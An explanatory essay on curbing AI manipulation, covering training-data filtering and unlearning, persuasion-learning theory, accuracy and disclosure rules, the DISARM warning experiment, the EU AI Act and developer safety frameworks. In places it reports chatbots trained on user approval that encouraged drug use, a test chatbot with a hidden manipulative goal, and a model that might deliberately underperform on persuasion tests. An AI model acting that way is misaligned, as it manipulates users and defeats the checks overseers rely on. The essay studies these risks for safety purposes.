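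Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a test case and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It worked better on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine.

Filtering knowledge of people out of training data would be much harder than filtering out virology, which has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents. A list of words that signal knowledge of people would have to include "wanted", "afraid" and "promised", and would flag most novels, news stories and emails. The remaining documents might be enough to train a system to prove theorems, but probably not to hold a conversation.

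Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what someone tells it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Chatbot users supply such passages about themselves all the time. A client who writes "I haven't slept since the fund fell" has told the chatbot how frightened they are. The chatbot doesn't learn from this how to exploit fear, but whoever runs it could paste a sales manual that explains how into its instructions.

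*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. Unlike filtering, it stopped models from using a passage they were given. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, while the same training had no such effect on the filtered models. Using both methods together worked best, although no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues describe unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate.

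### Looking for the part that reads minds

If a language model kept its understanding of people in one place, a developer could switch that part off. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a place using tests much like the pencil-box lesson that taught children about false beliefs. In one test, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside, and the model has to predict what Sam will tell a friend the bag contains.

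The researchers estimated how much a small change in each parameter would harm performance on these tests. If $H_{ii}$ is that estimate for parameter $i$, they chose the set $M$ of a given size $k$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in M}H_{ii}.$$

Disturbing these parameters also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. So the researchers dropped every parameter that mattered a lot for ordinary text and disturbed only the rest. In several models, changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters seriously damaged performance on the tests about beliefs, while changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters did not.

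The changes also damaged other abilities, so they don't give a developer a way to remove only the models of people. The language models became worse at repeating back a sequence they had just read, and most did worse on a general exam covering many subjects. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way many language models keep track of word order. A model that loses track of who read the label and who looked in the bag will fail the test about Sam, but it will also fail at much else. In models that handle word order differently, the researchers found no small set of parameters with this effect, and in one such model the changes improved the scores.

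Passing such tests may also matter less for persuasion than expected. *PerSo* (2026) tested language models and people on real arguments from an online forum where users invite others to change their minds. The best model was slightly more persuasive than the best person, but the best person was better than any model at working out what someone believed, intended and felt. Feelings were the hardest to work out for both people and models. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* also suggests that persuasion may not depend on this ability. A developer who made a model bad at working out what people think and feel might therefore still have a persuasive model, perhaps one that has learned which arguments usually work but not why.

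### Whether the ignorance would last

A system that starts out knowing nothing about people could learn about them from how they respond. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) works out how quickly this can happen in a situation like that of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

There, 30% of defendants were guilty, the judge needed guilt to be 50% likely, and the best investigation incriminated all the guilty and about 43% of the innocent. Now suppose the prosecutor doesn't know what would convince the judge, and has to find the right percentage by trying different investigations on a series of cases:

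| Share of innocent defendants incriminated | Chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | acquits |
| 25% | 63% | convicts |
| 37.5% | 53% | convicts |
| 43.75% | 49% | acquits |
| 40.63% | 51% | convicts |

Each result halves the range that the prosecutor still has to search. After five, the prosecutor knows that the best percentage lies between 40.63% and 43.75%, and after ten would know it to within a tenth of a percentage point. (Some cases teach nothing, because the investigation clears the defendant.)

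The prosecutor can do this without knowing what the judge believes or wants. The search would give the same answer in a town where 20% of defendants were guilty and the judge convicted at 37%. The general method similarly learns where the listener switches from one choice to another, without working out the listener's beliefs and preferences separately. The persuader ends up with a model of the listener, in the broad sense used here, but it contains very little psychology.

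Bacchiocchi and colleagues measure the cost of starting out ignorant as *regret*, which is how much the persuader loses compared with someone who used the best strategy from the beginning. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R_T=T\cdot\mathrm{OPT}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\phi_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the average payoff from the best strategy and $u(\phi_t)$ is the average payoff from the strategy $\phi_t$ that the persuader uses in round $t$. They prove that their method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt T$, and that no method can do better than this in every case. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Leaving aside constants, that is 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million.

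But the constants can be enormous. If there are $d$ possible states of the world and the listener has $n$ possible actions, the full bound is

$$R_T\le\widetilde O\left(\binom{d+n}{d}\,n^{3/2}\,d^{3}\sqrt{BT}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of digits it takes to write down the beliefs and preferences involved, and the symbol $\widetilde O$ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The prosecutor's problem has two states and two actions, so the first term is 6. With ten of each it is 184,756, and with twenty of each it is about 138 billion. A better method couldn't avoid this growth altogether, because Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that in some cases any persuader's regret grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. A simple choice such as whether to buy would therefore give away a listener's habits far sooner than a complicated one.

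The proof also assumes a listener who is unusually easy to study. The same listener, with the same preferences, returns every round and applies Bayes's rule perfectly. The persuader announces in advance how it will choose its messages, sees the true state each time, and then sees what the listener does. The listener always picks the best action for the current round, so a judge, for example, never acquits someone to teach the prosecutor to run better investigations. Real people get tired, change their minds and sometimes notice that someone is experimenting on them.

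*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) relaxes one of these assumptions by letting the listener consult a source that the persuader can't see. In its example, a shopping site's customers read reviews elsewhere before deciding whether to buy. As the site varies how favourable its own message is, the share of customers who buy changes in jumps, and each jump reveals how one kind of review affects them. Regret then grows like $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss is about 10% after 10,000 rounds and 3% after a million, again leaving aside constants. The persuader in this version starts with some knowledge, including what the customers want, and the customers have only two choices. The paper also mentions a result by Bollini and colleagues that this kind of learning is generally impossible in a related game with several unknown types of opponent.

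Filtering the training data would not be enough to keep models of people out of a system that could observe and remember how people respond. A developer could make the system start afresh in every conversation and never train it on users' reactions, which would leave it only a few exchanges with each person to learn from. But these precautions would also stop an AI tutor from finding out which of its explanations work.

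Training for results can also bring back a model's knowledge of people. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small language models learn some of the skill of anticipating another negotiator just from being rewarded for good deals. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 write out its reasoning about what the other side wanted and how it would react, then trained a small model to copy this reasoning. The small model negotiated better than one with ordinary training. Telling it to reason this way without the training had made it negotiate worse. If this works for negotiation, someone could restore a model's missing knowledge of people by training it to imitate a model that never lost it.

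Shah also worried that a very capable system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control them. It might learn quickly, and nobody would have trained it to treat those people well. Shah thought an AI kept to science and engineering might be the safer choice while AI was only somewhat more capable than people, but found it much more frightening at higher levels of capability.

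### What ignorance would cost

Shah's main objection was that people can't supervise an AI closely without teaching it about themselves. Engineers who only check whether an AI's bridge stands up reveal little about how they think. If they also comment on each step of the AI's reasoning, it can learn what engineers find convincing. Garrabrant agreed and saw this as a danger of close supervision. Using made-up numbers, Shah suggested that comments on reasoning might multiply what a physics AI learns about people by ten but add only 1% for a sales AI, which would have to learn about people anyway.

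Shah and Garrabrant drew different conclusions from this. Shah considered close supervision one of the most promising ways to make AI safe, and thought a developer who insisted on keeping an AI ignorant of people would lose much of it. Garrabrant thought that supervised and ignorant systems would go wrong in different ways, and that researchers should work on both because neither looked safe enough. Some of the training methods in the previous section would also be harder to use if the AI had to stay ignorant of people, since an overseer who approves each step reveals what overseers approve of, and a penalty for changing users' preferences requires a model of those preferences.

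An AI that knows little about people would also be less useful. Shah pointed out that an AI could do a vast number of things, and that every fact about what people want rules some of them out. An AI with few such facts will often do something nobody wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They wonder how anyone would make the future go well with a system that is, for example, brilliant at proving theorems but has no idea what people value.

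A teacher without a model of pupils can still explain things, but can't easily tell why a pupil has made a mistake. Suppose a pupil calculates 52 − 38 as 26. A tutor that knows only arithmetic can give the right answer, 14, and go through the method again. A tutor that also knows about pupils will recognise that this one took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and can explain why that doesn't work. The pupil may need that explanation, because repeating the method could leave the habit in place.

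Noticing that someone is being harmed also takes some understanding of people. An adviser who can't recognise panic won't think of telling a frightened client to wait a week before selling. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on all the data. Those researchers suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

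O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of general tendencies, such as toxicity, but not of precise facts that appear in few documents, such as facts about viruses. If so, manipulation is probably more like toxicity, because flattering a client or making one feel guilty doesn't require rare facts. Filtering out every description of manipulation might therefore produce a model that still manipulates people but is worse at recognising when it does. The risk may vary by subject, since Rathi and Radford found that they could still train their filtered models to behave well on medical questions.

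### Withholding only part of the knowledge

A developer could keep back the knowledge that helps a manipulator most and a teacher least. The table applies this to the financial adviser.

| What the adviser might know | How an honest adviser could use it | How a dishonest adviser could use it | Could a developer withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's employer and family | To judge how much risk the client can afford | To seem like a friend | Yes, unless the client mentions it |
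| The client hates disappointing people | To make it easy to say no | To make it hard to say no | Partly, because it shows in conversation |
| Frightened people buy protection | To recognise a rushed decision | To frighten the client first | Hardly, because so much text mentions it |
| The client thinks the fund is free | To correct the mistake | To keep quiet and make the sale | Not without losing the lesson |

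Personal details are the easiest to withhold, and explaining how fees work rarely requires them. But personalisation of this kind added little to persuasion on average, so withholding the details may not weaken a manipulator much. Withholding them could matter more for the few people whose records show that they are easy to exploit, such as someone who has already lost money to fraud. An honest adviser might also want to know who these people are, to take extra care with them. The developer could instead have the AI take that care with everyone, for example by always suggesting a day's wait before a large purchase.

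Weaknesses are harder to keep from a chatbot, because people reveal them as they talk. A client who apologises three times for asking a question has shown that they hate being a nuisance. The developer could delete this from the chatbot's memory afterwards to stop a record building up over months, but the chatbot would still have the information during the conversation.

A teacher most needs to know what a learner has misunderstood. In some subjects, an AI tutor can have this knowledge fairly safely. A tutor that knows a pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, could mislead the pupil about subtraction, but it would gain nothing by doing so unless its training rewarded something strange. The tutor could also work without a full model of the pupil. One program could read the pupil's work and pass on only the name of the mistake for another to use in choosing an explanation.

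Kumar and Garrabrant might not like this compromise. They argue that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea. A partial model can do harm, as when an honest adviser doesn't know that a client halves every figure. But their advice concerns very powerful AI, in which any knowledge of people might be dangerous. For a tutor with one narrow job, knowing only about arithmetic mistakes seems better than either extreme.

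Developers could also withhold knowledge only at certain times. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous biological knowledge in a separate database that its model can consult only when working for trusted users. A tutoring company could likewise let its chatbot see a pupil's record of mistakes during lessons, but not when offering the pupil's parents a more expensive subscription. The chatbot then couldn't use the pupil's trouble with fractions to warn the parents that their child will fail in June, unless it kept a memory of the lessons.

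This separation works because the lesson and the sale happen at different times and concern different things. The financial adviser's lesson and sale can't be separated this way, because the adviser teaches clients about the same product the adviser sells. If a client thinks the fund is free, a developer can't hide that belief from a dishonest adviser without also hiding it from an honest one. But the developer could have a system that sells nothing explain the fees.

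## Limits on what an AI may say or do

A company that sells the 2% product can let its advisers learn everything about their clients and still require them to state the total cost before any sale. An honest adviser loses almost nothing by following this rule, while a dishonest one may lose the sale. The company doesn't have to find out what either adviser wants. This makes limits on conduct attractive for AI, because developers find it hard to tell what goals a system has.

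But many of these limits rely on the system's training, so they are only as reliable as that training, just like safeguards that act on objectives. A limit leaves the system's objectives alone only if something outside the system enforces it, such as a separate program that checks each reply or a notice that the system can't remove.

### Requiring accuracy

A duty to state only what is accurate rules out lying, the method that required the least knowledge of the client in the fund fees example. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by more than half but barely weakened its arguments against them.

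Paltering is still possible under such a duty. Suppose a fund rose in 22 of the last 30 years, by 12% on average, and fell in the other 8, by 14% on average. Over all 30 years, it gained an average of about 5% a year. An adviser who talks only about the 8 bad years says nothing false, but a client who takes those years as typical will expect to lose 14% a year.

The company could also require advisers to state the 30-year average. The client would have the missing number, but the adviser could still spend one sentence on it and ten minutes on the crash. Some advisers in the Boston audit mentioned fees but said that 2% was not much above the industry average. A rule requiring them to mention the fee would not have stopped that, though requiring them to say how many dollars it would cost over twenty years might have done more. Each improvement depends on someone foreseeing the next way around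 the rule, which is easier when the rule covers advice about investment funds than when it covers a chatbot that will discuss anything.

Accuracy duties occasionally restrict honest speakers too. If a client halves every figure he hears, an adviser could no longer quote double the true fee so that he arrives at the right number. This is a small loss, because the adviser can explain the habit to the client instead.

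### Disclosing the aim

In the disclosure test in ethics, people imagine explaining their influence to the listener. A rule can require an actual explanation. For example, a bank's chatbot might have to open with "the bank earns a commission if you buy this product", so that the client can be suitably suspicious of what follows.

People who are told about an adviser's conflict of interest don't always become suspicious enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

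Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people sometimes followed advice more often after learning of the adviser's interest, even though they trusted it less. Refusing the advice would have suggested they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A client who hates disappointing people would therefore be better off learning about the commission from a letter and having a week to cancel. It is less clear how much of this applies to chatbots, since some people may not mind offending one.

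A notice can reveal only the aims its writer knows about. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on users' approval learned to encourage drug use. A developer could sincerely have written a notice saying the chatbot was there to support people.

### Flagging manipulative tactics

A tool monitoring a conversation could warn users about manipulation that the company never disclosed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 488 American adults who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

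About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that it could be manipulative. After that, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click to see the phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden goal it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

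After seven to ten messages, people without the warnings had moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with the warnings had moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, adjusted for topic, is about 8 to 16 points. People with the warnings also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.30. But the warnings lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to act on its advice. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final belief.

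The warnings seem to have worked without making most people confrontational. Participants who saw them did not resist in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

The main difficulty is that DISARM's warnings were based on the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and which hidden goal it would use. A company that was manipulating its users would be unlikely to supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and a language model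 scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them. The experiment is good evidence that correct warnings help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them for an ordinary chatbot.

False warnings could do harm, but the experiment couldn't measure that harm because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 16 manipulative ones and 98 honest ones, so about six in seven warnings would be false. Pupils who kept seeing false warnings might stop believing a good tutor, or stop reading the warnings.

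More detailed warnings don't necessarily help users. An early version of DISARM listed every tactic in a panel beside the conversation, and the twelve people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning tool might make people think it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when it would be better to leave. They suggest that a system could use the chatbot's plan to block a manipulative reply before anyone sees it. This would work only if the plan revealed the manipulation, and the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues almost always described its harmful advice as good for the user.

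### What the EU's law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. The first ban applies to an AI system that

- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- with the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
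- so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made,
- in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers only systems that meet all of its conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This makes the ban narrower than the ordinary idea of manipulation. If a chatbot frightened a client into the 2% product, the ban could well apply, since losing a third of one's savings over twenty years looks like significant harm. It probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that invented a penalty to stop a client from selling the cheap fund, because the client would end up better off.

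The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not always prove a bad aim. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This helps regulators deal with an algorithm that discovers manipulative tricks by trial and error, although it is slightly at odds with the word "purposefully".

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, again with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that exploited people's desperate need for money to sell them bad loans could fall under it. Gullibility and a tendency to give recent losses too much weight don't count unless they result from one of the listed causes.

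Neither ban mentions how well a system can persuade or how much it knows about people. Capability does matter elsewhere in the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that, from 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may break this ban by selling a system, even one meant for another purpose, that lacks adequate safeguards and whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. A similar rule for manipulation would be much harder to write, because any good tutor can change what people believe.

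Article 5 also bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, which is a limited form of withholding. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as facial images, so the ban probably doesn't stop an AI tutor from noticing frustration in what a pupil types.

### What developers' rules look at

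The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission, signing it is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A company that signs must decide whether the risk from its model is acceptable and reduce it if not.

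The chapter lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive separately from the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. A company that follows it would therefore have to assess both, and could find that a model was highly persuasive but showed no tendency to mislead.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more heavily on capability. It sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The 2026 framework still describes this level as exploratory. When a model reaches an earlier "alert threshold", staff examine how close it is to the critical level. If it reaches that level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable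 with its safeguards in place before releasing the model to outsiders.

The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by people who exploit a model's capabilities. A chatbot that learned to flatter and mislead because users rated those answers highly doesn't fit that description well, since nobody set out to misuse it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had a similar threshold: its highest level of persuasion risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead address persuasion through rules for the model's behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that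 persuasion was not even among the capabilities the company would keep researching. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, includes harmful manipulation among the main risks it assesses.

Someone who accepts step 4 might welcome OpenAI's change, since it replaced a test of capability with rules about use. But a capability threshold can lead a company to add safeguards before release, whereas an investigation of misuse starts after people have the model.

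OpenAI sets out its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for training and evaluation as well as a public reference. Under the 2025 versions, the model must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts count as possible ways of steering. The 2025 versions also forbid content aimed at manipulating the political views of particular people or groups, but allow persuasive political content for a broad audience. This rule on political content depends on whether a message exploits knowledge about its target. The rule might not make much difference to how far people change their minds, since personalisation added so little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

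The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude not to create false impressions, including by paltering with technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence and arguments, and may appeal to their emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test, treating it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them.

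These broad rules cover much more manipulation than a duty to be accurate does, but they are harder to enforce from outside. A separate program can check whether a fund charges 2%, but not easily whether ten minutes about a crash was too much emphasis. DISARM's failed attempt to identify tactics from text suggests that this won't be solved soon. Developers mostly have to train models to follow the broad rules and hope that the models have really learned them, so even a rule about conduct depends on the model's objectives.

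The table shows what each rule looks at.

| Rule | What it looks at | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Means, with an aim or effect, and harm | A ban |
| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Whom the system exploits, with an aim or effect, and harm | A ban |
| EU code of practice | Capability, tendency and large-scale effects | An assessment, and safeguards if needed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability | A closer look, then safeguards before release |
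| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, until 2025 | Capability | The same |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Aim and means | Limits on what the model does |
| Anthropic's constitution | Means, and respect for the listener's reason | Limits on what the model does |

### Using capability to decide where to look

Rules based mainly on capability lead to further checks, while rules that forbid manipulation use a different criterion. This division is sensible. Similarly, a factory that makes a lot of phosgene for plastics has done nothing wrong, but it has to declare the phosgene under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

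Suppose a regulator oversees 100 chatbots and can thoroughly investigate only ten. Ten of the chatbots can move people's beliefs by 10 points, and the other ninety can move them by 1 point. Each has the same number of users and the same 2% chance of secretly pursuing sales. The possible harm is then proportional to $10\times10=100$ for the persuasive group and $90\times1=90$ for the rest. By investigating the ten persuasive chatbots, the regulator covers $100/190\approx53\%$ of the possible harm, compared with 10% on average if it chose at random. Their capability is therefore a good reason to investigate them. But each still has a 98% chance of being honest, so capability is a very poor reason to punish their makers.

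Regulators can also try to measure a model's capability before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulation is difficult to detect in practice. Much of it would take place in private conversations, and the people affected may not notice. A single reply may look reasonable, with the harm visible only in how thousands of people's choices shift over several months. But tests before release can fail too, because a model that recognises a persuasion test and deliberately underperforms could score below a threshold it should have crossed.

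Safeguards against manipulation can also make AI less useful. If a regulator treated high persuasive ability as wrong in itself, developers would have to weaken the chatbots that are best at talking people out of false beliefs. Strict limits on conduct can also make chatbots less useful. For example, a health chatbot that could never cause alarm would be bad at getting someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. If a threshold for persuasive ability only triggers an investigation, an honest developer loses some time and money, but users keep access to the ability.

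Thresholds can weaken when competitors release similar models. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add little risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI went further in its 2025 update and said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Each company may be right about its own release, but if they all reason this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

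A regulator who looked only at the most capable models would also miss some manipulation. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval was a small model, and it would probably have fallen below a threshold for average persuasive ability. Regulators therefore need to follow up complaints and check widely used chatbots that no test has found unusually persuasive.
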